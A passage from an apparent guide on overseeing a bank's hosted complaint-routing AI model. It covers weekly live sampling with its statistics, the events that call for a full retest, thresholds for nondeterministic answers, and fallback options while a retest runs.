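| Live sample | Reads 50 random complaints a week and notes which version routed each | Whether an independent expert agrees with the readings, and whether live results match the release test |
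| Full retest | Repeats all the tests after certain events | Whether each event led to a retest, and how long it took |

The live sample supports a separate claim about each version. A version that stays live for a month will have about 200 reviewed complaints. If reviewers find no more than four misroutings, the bank can be 95% confident that the version's error rate was below 5%. A version with a true rate of 1% would meet this standard about 95% of the time, but one with a rate of 2% would meet it only 63% of the time. If a version fails, reviewers should therefore read more complaints before anyone withdraws it. Because weekly samples are slow to reveal a problem, reviewers should also read more complaints just after a release, for instance 59 in the first week, and fewer later in the month.

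A full retest needs a new random sample of complaints, a separate sample of regulated ones, new hidden letters and a comparison with the original version's saved answers. The bank should carry one out when:

- the provider replaces the model or announces its retirement
- somebody makes a change that isn't on the list
- the model name, the fingerprint or a weekly rerun of old letters reveals a change that nobody recorded
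- the regulator changes the definition of a regulated complaint
- the share of complaints going to the regulated queue moves outside its usual range and nobody can explain why
- six months have passed since the last full retest.

The weekly rerun needs a threshold, because a hosted model may give slightly different answers even when nothing has changed. The bank can set one by running the same letters several times in one week and counting how many answers vary.

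The FDA's plans assume that the manufacturer decides when a new version goes live. The bank can't hold back a version that its provider has already switched on, so its plan also needs a fallback for the days or weeks a retest takes. Unlike Fibresolve, which can return to version 1, the bank may have no earlier version available. Clerks could sort the complaints by hand, but at ten minutes each, about 1,150 complaints a week would occupy five people full time. A bank that no longer employs those clerks should keep a second model from another provider ready, already put through the same release test.
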